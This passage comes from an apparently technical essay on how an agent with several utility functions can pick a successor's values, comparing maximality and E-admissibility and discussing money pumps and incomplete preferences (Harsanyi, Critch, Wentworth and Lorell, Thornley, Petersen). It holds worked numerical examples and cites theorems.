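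2. Expected utility is linear in probabilities. By step 1, v stays the same along any change that leaves all the agent's functions the same. By a standard result in linear algebra, v is then a weighted sum of those functions, plus a constant.
3. An extra unit of health with no change in knowledge is an improvement, so the weight on health must be positive. The same goes for knowledge.

Suppose a successor maximises health + knowledge + 0.01 × statues. Offered C, which has no statues, or a design with 6.9 units of health, 6 of knowledge and 20 statues, it chooses the second design because 13.1 is more than 13, even though C dominates that design. A successor that values statues at all, however little, will sacrifice health or knowledge for them on some menu.

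*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) gives a more general theorem that covers planners with incomplete or lexicographic preferences. It replaces the weighted sum with a linear transformation of the individuals' representations.

Neither theorem determines which weights the agent should choose. Several sets of weights may describe the same successor. If the agent's utility functions are health, knowledge and health + knowledge, the weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, −1) all produce health + knowledge.

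One might hope for a general rule that takes any set of utility functions and returns one complete ranking for the successor. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, proves that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The ranking satisfies independence and doesn't count every pair of options as equally good.
- Two options are equally good if every function in the set scores them equally.
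- The ranking of two options depends only on the scores that those two receive.

His theorem is about societies whose members have incomplete preferences, but it also covers a society of one. He shows that under these conditions only the range of score differences matters, and a ranking that holds for one range also holds for any range inside it. Suppose one option's advantage over another ranges from −5 to 5 across the functions in the set. Swapping the options leaves the range unchanged, so a complete ranking must count them as equally good. But C's advantage over E ranges from 3 to 4, which lies inside that range, so C and E must also be equally good. The same reasoning makes every pair equally good. Whoever chooses the weights therefore has to use more than each pair's own scores, for instance by fixing a scale from the best and worst options available.

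### Successors with different values

On a single menu, a successor with quite different values may choose just as well as one that maximises a weighted sum. Suppose a successor cares only about bridges and can bring about the results of A, B or C, which would also include 2, 2 and 5 bridges respectively. It chooses C, so its value vector is (7, 6), the same as that of a successor that values health and knowledge equally.

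On these three results, the number of bridges happens to equal health + knowledge − 8, so the two successors also rank every lottery over the results the same way. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes the general pattern. If the individuals' utility functions are diverse enough on a menu, any expected utility preferences over that menu correspond to some linear combination of those functions. Harsanyi's condition is therefore very weak when it applies to only one menu.

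The combination may also have negative weights. For example, a successor that maximises health − knowledge chooses A from the original five designs. A is undominated, so under maximality the agent may install this successor. If F were also available, the successor would score it at 11 and A at 10, so it would choose F even though A dominates F.

The successor that likes bridges would also choose badly from other menus, since it would prefer six bridges with no health or knowledge to C. Whether this rules it out depends on which offers the agent expects it to face. If there is a 1% chance of that offer and the successor otherwise chooses C, its value vector is (6.93, 5.94). A successor that values health and knowledge equally gets (7, 6) and dominates it. But if the only alternatives are A and B, the successor that likes bridges is undominated, and the agent may install it despite knowing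 the risk.

A value vector already includes the successor's predicted behaviour on every menu it may face, weighted by probability. An agent with accurate predictions therefore has no further reason to require a weighted sum. The guarantee is useful to an agent that can read a successor's utility function but cannot predict which menus the successor will face.

### When beliefs differ as well

So far, all the agent's functions have used the same probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes this too, and it fails if individuals have their own subjective probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Two people who build a successor together may well disagree about the facts. The problem can also arise for a single agent if its preferences correspond to a set of probability and utility pairs.

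In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved the result described earlier, that two such people have no intermediate compromise if they differ in both beliefs and values but rank at least two prizes the same way. A short calculation shows why.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two people's probabilities for state 1, and let a₁ and a₂ be the utilities they give to the middle outcome, with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. A compromise has its own probability p and utility a. By Harsanyi's reasoning, it must value every gamble at a weighted average of the two people's expected utilities, with a weight of λ on the first person. Three gambles are enough to produce a contradiction:

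- The best outcome in state 1, and otherwise the worst, gives p = λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂.
- The middle outcome in both states gives a = λa₁ + (1 − λ)a₂.
- The middle outcome in state 1, and otherwise the worst, gives pa = λp₁a₁ + (1 − λ)p₂a₂.

The first two equations determine pa, which falls short of the value in the third by λ(1 − λ)(p₁ − p₂)(a₁ − a₂). If the people differ in both beliefs and values, this difference is zero only when λ is 0 or 1, so all the weight must go to one person's beliefs and values. In the earlier two-state example, with λ at 1/2, the products are 0.05 and 0.065.

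*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a sequel, lets the value of a prize depend on the state, but the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive.

### Weights that shift with evidence

Critch found that two people can build a successor whose policy is undominated, provided that the successor doesn't have to combine their beliefs into one probability distribution and their values into one utility function. Each person evaluates the successor's policy with their own probabilities and utilities. If the successor can mix policies, the undominated ones maximise the weighted sum w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂), where Eᵢ is the expectation under person i's beliefs and Uᵢ is person i's utility function.

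Suppose the successor will observe something before it acts. Each person's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations, with each one weighted by the probability that the person gives it. What the successor does after observation o affects only the part of the sum for o. It should therefore maximise

w₁P₁(o)E₁(U₁ | o) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(U₂ | o).

Each person's initial weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to the observation. The successor therefore shifts weight toward the values of whoever predicted the observation better. If both people gave it the same probability, their relative weights don't change, which is the special case of Harsanyi's fixed weights.

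For example, suppose one person cares about health and gives an observation a probability of 0.9, while the other cares about knowledge and gives it 0.3. Both weights start at 0.5. If the successor makes the observation, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to sum to one. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, and the rescaled weights are 0.125 and 0.875.

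Now let the successor choose among the results of A, B and C after it learns whether the observation occurs. With fixed equal weights, it always chooses C, which scores 6.5 against 5 each for A and B. With shifting weights, it chooses A if the observation occurs, since A scores 7.5 and C scores 6.75. If the observation doesn't occur, it chooses B, which scores 8.75 against 6.125 for C.

| Plan | Health expected by the first person | Knowledge expected by the second person |
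|---|---|---|
| C in either case | 7 | 6 |
| A after the observation, otherwise B | 9 | 7 |

The plan with shifting weights is better by each person's own standards. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each of them expects a value of 27. With fixed weights, the robot either splits the cake, which gives each of them 20, or favours one person whatever the colour. Even if it uses the colour to break ties, at least one of them expects no more than 20.

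The shifting weights don't contradict the theorem from 1989, because the successor doesn't combine one probability distribution with one utility function. Critch shows that it acts as if some hidden fact, which he calls a fiction, determined both how the world works and which utility function is correct, and as if the weights were its probabilities for the two possibilities. He also assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If one had relevant information that the other lacked, they would have reason to share it before settling on a policy.

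The two people accept the plan with shifting weights for incompatible reasons. If the observation has probability t, the plan yields 10t units of health and 10(1 − t) of knowledge on average. It beats C on health only if t is above 0.7, and on knowledge only if t is below 0.4, so no single probability satisfies both conditions. At 0.6, the average of the two beliefs, the plan yields (6, 4) and C dominates it. Economists have studied weaker Pareto principles for groups whose members hold different beliefs. Under one of them, described in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), every probability distribution that the group uses must be an average of its members' distributions. All such averages here lie between 0.3 and 0.9, so none makes the plan better than C on both goods.

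Two people who have agreed to disagree may still want to bet, since each expects to gain. The case for shifting weights is weaker when a single agent is unsure about both the facts and its values. Unless it has a reason to link the higher probability to health and the lower one to knowledge, it should consider all four combinations of probability and value, as Levi recommends, so each value vector has four entries.

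| Plan | Health, probability 0.9 | Health, probability 0.3 | Knowledge, probability 0.9 | Knowledge, probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C in either case | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| A after the observation, otherwise B | 9 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Neither plan dominates the other, so the agent may build a successor that always chooses C. One such successor starts with equal weights on all four combinations of belief and good. After the observation, the successor gives more weight to the belief that predicted it, but each belief is paired equally with health and knowledge, so the total weight on each good stays at one half.

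## How many successors each rule permits

E-admissibility over every weighting permits three of the five designs, but infinitely many utility functions lead to those three. Each weight on health between 4/11 and 2/3 gives a different utility function, and a successor that maximises any of these functions chooses C. The number of permitted successors therefore depends on whether one counts utility functions, behaviours or outcomes.

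### Utility functions, behaviours and outcomes

With k utility functions, a weighted sum has k weights that must add up to one, so k − 1 of them can vary freely. The possible weights form a line segment for two functions, a triangle for three, and a nine-dimensional set for ten. k should count only functions that can't be built by combining the others. The set {health, knowledge, health + knowledge} has three members, but any weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of health and knowledge, so there is still only one exchange rate to choose. The agent's preferences determine the dimension k − 1, even though sets with different numbers of functions can represent the same preferences.

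Behaviours are policies, and many policies can lead to the same outcome. Suppose a successor's policy covers ten situations that will never arise, with two possible actions in each. The policy then has 1,024 versions with the same value vector, and the agent has no reason to care which one it installs. The number of behaviours also depends on how finely one describes them. For an agent that compares successors only by their results, the most informative count is the number of different value vectors.

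One utility function can also permit many outcomes. Jansen and colleagues prove that E-admissibility permits a lottery exactly when every option in the lottery is best or tied for best under the same function in the set. At a weight of 2/3 on health, A and C tie for first, so this weighting permits every lottery over A and C, and each lottery has a different expected value vector.

### Curved and straight frontiers

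If the agent can adjust a successor's design continuously, it has infinitely many designs to choose from. On the quarter circle where health² + knowledge² = 100, each weighting selects a different design. Equal weights select (7.07, 7.07), a weight of 0.6 on health selects (8.32, 5.55), and a weight of 0.9 selects (9.94, 1.10). The shape of the frontier determines whether the two main rules permit the same designs.

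| Available designs | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits | Weightings that permit a given intermediate design |
|---|---|---|---|
| health² + knowledge² = 100 | All | All | One, different for each design |
| health + knowledge = 10 | All | All | Equal weights only |
| √health + √knowledge = √10 | All | (10, 0) and (0, 10) | None |

In the last row the frontier curves inwards, and its middle design achieves only 2.5 units of each good. Nothing on the menu dominates that design, but for any weighting, at least one of the two end designs scores higher. Maximality permits infinitely many designs, while E-admissibility permits only the two ends.

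An infinite set of permitted designs may still contain little variety. On the quarter circle, a design's score equals the best possible score multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that design and the best one, measured at the origin. A gap of 8.1 degrees lowers the score by 1%. A set of six well-spaced designs therefore includes, for every weighting, one that scores within 1% of the best, and two designs are enough to come within 10%.

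### Undominated designs in a random menu

For a finite menu, we can ask how many designs would be undominated if their scores were random. Suppose there are n designs and d utility functions, and each score is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, so there are no ties. The choice of distribution doesn't matter, because dominance depends only on how each function orders the designs.

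With two functions, health and knowledge, we can sort the designs by health from best to worst. A design is then undominated if it has more knowledge than every design before it. The first design always passes, the second passes with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on, so the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For five designs this is about 2.3. Four of the five designs in the original example are undominated. Only 11 in 120 random menus of five would have at least that many, so in that sense the example involves an unusual amount of conflict between health and knowledge.

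Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Milton Sobel published the general result in 1966. As restated by Bai, Chao and colleagues (1998), in *On the Variance of the Number of Maxima in Random Vectors*, the expected number of undominated options is

Σ (−1)^(k−1) × (n choose k) / k^(d−1),

where k runs from 1 to n. For large n and a fixed number of functions, it is close to (ln n)^(d−1)/(d − 1)!.

The alternating sum is awkward to evaluate for large n, but Bai and colleagues also give a recurrence that calculates each value from those for fewer functions. With 1,000 designs, the sum of the reciprocals is 7.485 and the sum of the squared reciprocals is 1.644. The result for three functions is half the sum of 7.485² and 1.644, or 28.8. The same method gives the other values in the table.

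| Utility functions | Expected undominated designs out of 1,000 | Large-n approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 157 | 95 |
| 10 | 765 | 99 |

Maximality permits less than 1% of the menu when the agent has two utility functions and about three quarters when it has ten. The approximation for the number of permitted successors is adequate for two or three functions, but for ten it is off by a factor of nearly eight because it assumes that n is enormous compared with d.

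Individual menus vary around these averages. For two functions, the variance is the sum of the reciprocals minus the sum of their squares, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 for 1,000 designs. *Fast Linear Expected-Time Algorithms for Computing Maxima and Convex Hulls* (Bentley, Clarkson and Levine, 1993) reports simulations of ten menus of 65,536 options for each number of functions from two to five. On average, 13.2, 61.6, 268.9 and 881.6 options were undominated, compared with 11.7, 68.9, 274.7 and 833 from the exact formula.

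An argument that Bentley and colleagues use to design a fast algorithm also explains why the number of functions matters so much. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 designs and two functions, the probability that some design scores above 0.917 on both is at least 0.999. That design dominates every design that scores below 0.917 on both, which is about 84% of the menu. With ten functions, the threshold falls to 0.392, and fewer than one design in 10,000 scores below it on all ten, so a single good design eliminates almost none of its rivals.

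With enough functions, dominance eliminates nothing. The chance that one random design dominates another is 1/2^d, where d is the number of functions, because it must score higher on every function. A menu of 1,000 designs has 999,000 ordered pairs, so with 20 functions we should expect the first design to dominate the second in about 0.95 of them. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that the number of dominated options has approximately a Poisson distribution when d is close to 2.885 × ln n, where n is the number of options. For 1,000 designs, this is 19.9. The chance that all 1,000 are undominated is therefore about 39% with 20 functions. With 30 functions it is above 99.9%.

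All these results assume that the scores are independent. More options are undominated when the frontier forces trade-offs. When Bentley and colleagues drew options uniformly from the inside of a quarter circle, the number undominated grew like the square root of n, so quadrupling the menu doubled it. With two independent functions, quadrupling a menu of any size adds only about 1.4 undominated options on average.

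### Designs that come first under some weighting

E-admissibility permits fewer designs, and counting them requires knowing more than how each utility function ranks the designs. The permitted designs are the corners facing higher scores on the convex hull, which is the smallest convex shape containing all the designs' scores, plotted as points. Taking square roots of the scores leaves every ranking unchanged but can change which designs are corners, so the results for E-admissibility apply only to particular distributions.

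*Random polytopes in a convex polytope* (Bárány and Buchta, 1993) gives the expected number of corners when the points are spread evenly inside any polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or a cube). For a square, the leading term is (8/3) × ln n. By symmetry, a quarter of these corners lie near the square's best corner, where both scores are high. E-admissibility therefore permits about (2/3) × ln n designs, compared with ln n under maximality.

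The gap widens with more functions. If we apply the same formula to a cube in d dimensions and count only the corners of the hull near the cube's best corner, the ratio between the leading terms is d!/(d + 1)^(d−1). This is 2/3 for two functions, 3/8 for three and about 9% for five. These ratios describe very large menus. The approximation for maximality was already poor at 1,000 designs and five functions, so the actual proportion for a menu of that size could be quite different.

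Real data can also show how many options a free choice of weights permits. The 1985 *Places Rated Almanac* scored 329 metropolitan areas in the United States on nine criteria and ranked them by the unweighted total. *Analysis of data from the Places Rated Almanac* (Becker, Denby and colleagues, 1987) proposed alternatives to this ranking. According to Bentley and colleagues, 134 of the areas can come first under some choice of weights, and 150 can come last. E-admissibility would therefore permit a person who cared about all nine criteria, but recognised no exchange rates between them, to move to any of those 134 areas, which make up 41% of the list.

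Bentley and colleagues don't report how many of the areas are undominated. Setting aside ties, the number must be at least 134, since a city that comes first under some weighting cannot be worse than another on every criterion. If the nine scores were independent, the exact formula would give an expected count of about 260. The actual number could be higher or lower, because a large city may do well on both health care and the arts, which makes dominance more likely, but may also have expensive housing and more crime, which makes it less likely. According to mldata (2005), a repository that distributes the scores, lower numbers are better for housing and crime, so a count must reverse those two criteria first.

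### When the number grows exponentially

A successor built from optional parts can have far more undominated versions than it has parts. Suppose three optional modules add 1, 2 and 4 units of health and remove 1, 3 and 9 units of knowledge, respectively. The eight combinations change the two totals as follows.

| Modules installed | Change in health | Change in knowledge | Best under some weighting? |
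|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| First | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Second | 2 | −3 | No |
| First and second | 3 | −4 | Yes |
| Third | 4 | −9 | No |
| First and third | 5 | −10 | No |
| Second and third | 6 | −12 | No |
| All three | 7 | −13 | Yes |

Each row has more health and less knowledge than the one above it, so none dominates another and maximality permits all eight. E-admissibility permits four: the designs with no modules, the first module, the first two, and all three. This is because, as the weight on health rises from 0 to 1, the first module becomes worth adding, then the second, then the third. If each further module adds twice as much health and removes three times as much knowledge as the one before, 20 modules give 1,048,576 undominated designs, of which E-admissibility permits only 21.

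The modules could just as well be decisions. A successor that makes 20 separate yes-or-no choices with these effects would have over a million permitted policies under maximality.

This example depends on carefully chosen numbers. *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima* (2011) notes that the undominated set can be exponentially large even with two objectives, but is not in many cases of interest. Researchers have tried to explain the difference by letting an adversary choose a problem and then perturbing its numbers at random. The expected number of undominated solutions is then usually far below the worst case.

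The paper proves a lower bound on the average number of undominated combinations. Suppose each of m modules has random effects on two utility functions, and each effect is as likely to be positive as negative. The convex hull of all the combinations has 2m corners. Each corner would be undominated under at least one of the four ways of choosing whether higher or lower values of each utility function are better. By symmetry, the expected number of undominated combinations is at least a quarter of 2m, or m/2. With 20 modules, that is at least 10 out of about a million. An agent that assembles its successor from parts should therefore expect several undominated designs, but it will have a million of them only if the parts' effects conflict systematically.

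### What shrinks the permitted set

Positively correlated utility functions leave fewer undominated designs. If health and knowledge rank the designs identically, only one is undominated, and if they rank them in opposite orders, all of them are. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, one of two random designs dominates the other with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This is 50% when the scores are uncorrelated, 86% at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at −0.9. An agent with many utility functions may therefore still have few undominated designs to choose among if, for instance, the functions all reward general competence.

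**Narrower weights** can have an even larger effect. Take the agent that accepts trades at two to one, whose functions are 2 × health + knowledge and health + 2 × knowledge, and let the health and knowledge scores again be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Near the best corner, a design falls short of a perfect score by some amount on each good. Let x be health's share of the total shortfall. For a total shortfall of s, the designs that would beat this one occupy an area of s² × (1 + 2x − 2x²)/4. The design survives if no other design falls in that area. Averaging over all possible shortfalls, the expected number of undominated designs in a large menu is

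∫₀¹ 2/(1 + 2x − 2x²) dx ≈ 1.52.

For an agent that accepts trades at two to one, the expected number of undominated designs doesn't depend on n, the size of the menu. It is about 1.5 whether the menu has 1,000 designs or a million, whereas an agent that refuses all trades can expect 7.5 on the smaller menu and 14.4 on the larger. For the agent that refuses all trades, the design with the highest health score is always undominated, even if it achieves almost no knowledge. The other agent rejects that design if another comes close to the best on both goods. So the permitted set can be small even if the agent has no exact exchange rate between the goods, as long as it can rule out the extreme rates.

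The same thing happens with probabilities in an example from Jansen and colleagues. An investor compares ten stocks whose payoffs depend on which of five economic scenarios occurs. One stock pays less than another in all five scenarios, which leaves nine undominated. The formula gives 8.1 for ten random options and five functions. The investor then limits the probability of each scenario, such as 10% to 30% for the first. With these limits, maximality permits three stocks and E-admissibility two.

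Adding one design that is high in both goods can reduce the permitted set to a single member. A design at (10, 10) would dominate all five original designs and become the only one the agent may install. A design lower on either good would leave A or B undominated. For the agent that trades at two to one, a design at (7, 7) is enough, because it scores 21 on both of that agent's functions and none of the original five scores above 20 on either.

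Such a design is unlikely when the functions are independent. The probability that one of n random designs ranks first on all d functions is 1/n^(d−1), or one in a thousand for 1,000 designs and two functions. A longer menu makes this less likely, but makes it more likely that some design is nearly the best on both. A nearly best design doesn't eliminate the specialists for an agent that refuses all trades.

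### How strongly a rule permits a design

Counting successors treats A, B and C alike, although some rank first under a wider range of weightings than others. Jansen and colleagues measure these ranges in two ways. The maximal extent is the greatest distance between two weightings (in their paper, probability distributions) that rank the option first. The uniform extent is half the width of the largest region of a fixed, cube-like shape that fits inside the set of such weightings.

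| Design | Weights on health that rank it first | Maximal extent | Uniform extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| B | 0 to 4/11 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| C | 4/11 to 2/3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With two utility functions, the uniform extent is half the maximal extent, so the two measures always agree about which design has more support. With three or more, the region of favourable weightings may be long and thin, with a large maximal extent and a small uniform extent. The two E-admissible stocks have maximal extents of about 0.15 and 0.20, but both have a uniform extent of 0.025. An investor could cite the maximal extent as a reason to choose the second stock, but the uniform extent favours neither.

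The exchange rate w/(1 − w) is the number of units of knowledge that one unit of health is worth. If we compare rates by their ratios, the size of a range doesn't depend on the units of health and knowledge. C comes first when the rate is between 4/7 and 2, a range that spans a factor of 3.5. A comes first at every rate above 2 and B at every rate below 4/7, so both of their ranges span an unlimited factor. This method therefore gives no useful comparison between A and B for an agent that rules out no exchange rate.

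If the agent accepts only rates between 1/4 and 4, the range for A spans a factor of 2 and the range for B a factor of about 2.3. C then has the widest range of the three, though with looser limits the range for A or B would be wider. The limits are a judgement about how much health and knowledge matter, so this method cannot replace the exchange rates that the agent lacks.

The rule that Jansen and colleagues place between maximality and E-admissibility also depends on the choice of units. In the original units, it permits D only if the agent's tolerance, the amount by which the weights supporting D against different rivals may differ, is at least 3/14, or about 0.21. If health is measured in units ten times as large, a tolerance of about 0.05 is enough. With a tolerance of 0.1, the rule therefore forbids D in the original units and permits it in the new ones.

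For the stocks, the weights are probabilities, so the tolerance has a fixed meaning. One stock is maximal but not E-admissible, and the rule already permits it at a tolerance of 0.01. Jansen and colleagues argue that this stock could be preferable to the two E-admissible ones because it is nearly E-admissible and is also the maximin choice.

D misses by a wider margin. It needs a tolerance of 0.43 in the original units on the measure used for the stocks, which adds up the differences in all the weights. A test based on exchange rates again doesn't depend on the units. D is at least as good as A when a unit of health is worth at most one unit of knowledge, and at least as good as C when a unit of health is worth at least 2.5 units of knowledge. An agent that allowed the two rates to differ by a factor of 2.5 or more would permit four of the five designs, and an agent with a stricter limit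 would permit three.

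## Whether an agent with incomplete preferences should complete them

An agent can fill the gaps in its preferences by installing a successor with complete preferences. For example, a successor that maximises health + knowledge ranks every pair of designs or counts them as equal. The agent can also leave itself unchanged and keep the gaps. Whether maximality or E-admissibility permits leaving itself unchanged depends on what the agent will then do when its preferences don't settle a choice.

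### An unmodified agent that picks at random

Suppose the agent can install a design today or wait until tomorrow, when its unmodified self will choose among A, B and C. It expects to pick each with probability 1/3. Waiting then yields an expected (10 + 0 + 7)/3 = 5.67 units of health and (0 + 10 + 6)/3 = 5.33 of knowledge. Installing C today yields 7 and 6, which dominates waiting, so both rules forbid waiting. If the draw also includes D, waiting yields an expected 6.5 and 4.25, which C also dominates.

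The exact odds matter little. C dominates waiting whenever A accounts for between 40% and 70% of the agent's chance of picking A or B. Outside that range, a lottery dominates waiting. For example, an agent that picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time expects (8, 2), but an even lottery over A and C has an expected value of (8.5, 3). As before, when lotteries are available, random picks are safe only if they leave out A or leave out B.

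The calculation counts against picking at random. To avoid doing that, an agent with incomplete preferences needs to plan its choice, but it doesn't need to form new preferences. If it plans today to choose C tomorrow, waiting also yields (7, 6). It doesn't have to start preferring C to A or B, and following the plan won't require it to act against a preference, because it will still have no preference among the three tomorrow. It could also plan to choose A, since nothing dominates (10, 0).

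Some agents can reject even this much. On Lederman's theory without Independence, the agent need not prefer C to the random pick, because it does not prefer C to A or to B. The agent might also have no probabilities for its own future picks, in which case it would have to consider every distribution over A, B and C. Waiting yields 10 units of health if the agent is certain to pick A, and 10 units of knowledge if it is certain to pick B. No design does at least as well as waiting in both cases, so maximality permits waiting. E-admissibility also permits it, because waiting yields as much health as the best design if the agent is certain to pick A.

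This second escape applies in few cases. A program that calls a random number generator has known odds, and even rough odds are enough to rule the escape out. An agent that knows only that A's share is between 40% and 70% should still prefer C to waiting.

### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell make a more general argument for completing preferences. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

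| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share one pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another. Like the subagents described earlier, each can veto a swap, so they accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of those. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Their vetoes therefore block the route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, even though both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom.

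Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. The pair would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether John and David both gain from giving up their vetoes depends on the offers. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and receive a single offer, which is pepperoni 75% of the time and anchovy 25%. If both give up their vetoes, they lose anchovy more often than they gain it, and David ends up worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract, so that John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3.

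| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Randomised contract | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |

The randomised contract leaves the frequency of anchovy unchanged and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is always possible. John's concession makes anchovy more frequent and David's makes it less frequent, so they can set the probability of one concession to 1 and adjust the probability of the other until the two effects cancel.

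The argument applies when preferences are strongly incomplete, which means that the agent prefers one option to another and ranks a third against neither. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern, in which the agent prefers A+ to A but ranks B against neither. Without strong incompleteness, the unranked options fall into groups, and a single utility function can give every option in a group the same number. Under the randomised contract, David keeps his veto two thirds of the time. The pair then still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but a single function can represent their choices by giving the two toppings equal utility. Adding a slightly better anchovy pizza to the menu would make their preferences strongly incomplete again.

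Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them can always gain by signing another contract. They concede several problems with this:

- **Short-sighted trading.** John and David ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this is realistic if a designer, or a training process, shapes the preferences of a short-sighted trader in advance. If the traders do look ahead, the value of a topping depends on what they could later swap it for. That changes with time and new information, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.
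- **Shared beliefs.** If John and David disagree about which offers to expect, there may be no contract that both find attractive. In the simple case above, this happens if John's odds of an anchovy offer are more than four times David's, for example if John thinks it has a 60% chance and David 20%. The essay suggests that they might still find a deal by adding bets or insurance.

### Planning ahead

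The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the argument assumes the agent trades by a short-sighted veto, refusing any swap that isn't itself an improvement. Suppose such an agent runs A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A+, at (11, 0). It refuses the first swap and keeps A, although it could have had A+. Thornley proposes instead that the agent compare whole sequences of trades, discard any sequence whose result another available sequence dominates, and choose freely among the rest. This agent ends up with A+ or B rather than A, and still has no preference between A+ and B.

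Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that agents can use probabilities. If the second swap has a 50% chance of being available and the agent would accept it, giving up A for B yields (5.5, 5) on average. The agent doesn't rank this against A's (10, 0), so it may keep A. If the agent doesn't foresee the second swap at all, it may lose A+, but it won't know it and so has no reason to change its preferences.

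The same reply works for the pizza example. Before John and David know which topping they will start with, they can adopt a policy of always trading mushroom for anchovy, and of trading anchovy for pepperoni a third of the time. This gives them everything the randomised contract does without changing their preferences. But once they have an anchovy pizza, David can only lose by accepting pepperoni, so the policy no longer benefits both of them.

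Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might be right to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but only if some series of offers are more likely than others. Suppose the agent will face one of two equally likely situations. In the first, choosing A means missing A+, and in the second, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so making it always choose A or always choose B wouldn't help.

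He also concedes that an agent has a reason to resist a modification that would reverse one of its preferences, but not one that would fill a gap. If the agent has no preference between A and B, and its successor always chose A, the present agent would not prefer a different choice. So even if nothing forces the agent to complete its preferences, the gaps themselves don't prevent it from doing so.

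### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this kind of reply into a set of theorems about money pumps, which are series of choices that leave an agent with something worse than it could have had. A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require it to accept the loss, and non-forcing if they only permit it. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it avoids both kinds.

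Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers at each point the plans that its preferences permit, and chooses one that none of the others dominated at an earlier point. Strong maximality removes every option that the agent likes less than another, and then any option that it counts as equally good as a removed one. For transitive preferences, this is the same as maximality. Suppose an agent has given up A for B and can now swap B for a worse version of A, at (9, 0). Its present preferences permit the swap, since it doesn't rank (9, 0) against (0, 10), but the rule forbids it because the agent could have kept A.

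The results Petersen proves for several kinds of agent require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. All transitive preferences meet this condition.

- **Short-sighted agents** that use strong maximality cannot be forced into a loss when they know the result of each choice. They can still choose one by accident.
- **Agents that make a new plan at each step** avoid accidental losses too if they use Dynamic Strong Maximality. They end up only with results that were undominated at the start. Under uncertainty, this holds if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
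- **Agents that predict their own later choices** and work backwards from them have the same guarantee without this restriction. For these agents, strong maximality alone is not enough.

The easiest case is an agent that chooses a plan at the start and always sticks to it, since it never carries out a plan that looked worse than another when it chose. Together, these results show that an agent can avoid dominated plans without completing its preferences.

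An agent could still gradually lose its freedom of choice as its past decisions rule out more of its options. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't occur if the agent knows from the start which choices it will face, or at least assigns them probabilities, because the agent then chooses among complete plans and its preferences permit the same plans throughout. He supports this part of his case with a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

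Trammelling can occur if the agent discovers options it had never considered. Suppose it chooses B over A+, believing that this is its last choice, and then finds that it can swap B for A. It has no preference between A and B, but it has already turned down A+, which is better than A. The extended version of Petersen's rule therefore requires it to keep B.

He proves that this has a limit. Suppose the possible results fall into classes, and the agent ranks every pair within a class but no pair from different classes. Then, however many choices the agent faces, it stays free to choose among at least as many results as there are classes. The five designs form four classes: A, B and D by themselves, and C together with E. The agent can therefore always choose freely among A, B, C and D when they are available.

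However, adding a design that achieves nothing, at (0, 0), is enough to break down the classes. It is worse than the other five, so the agent can compare it with both A and B, but the agent still can't compare A with B. Another of Petersen's results still applies. It guarantees a free choice among available options that the agent doesn't rank against one another, as long as no possible result is better than any of them. A, B, C and D meet this condition, but each would lose the guarantee if a better version of it appeared.

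### Does following a plan amount to having complete preferences?

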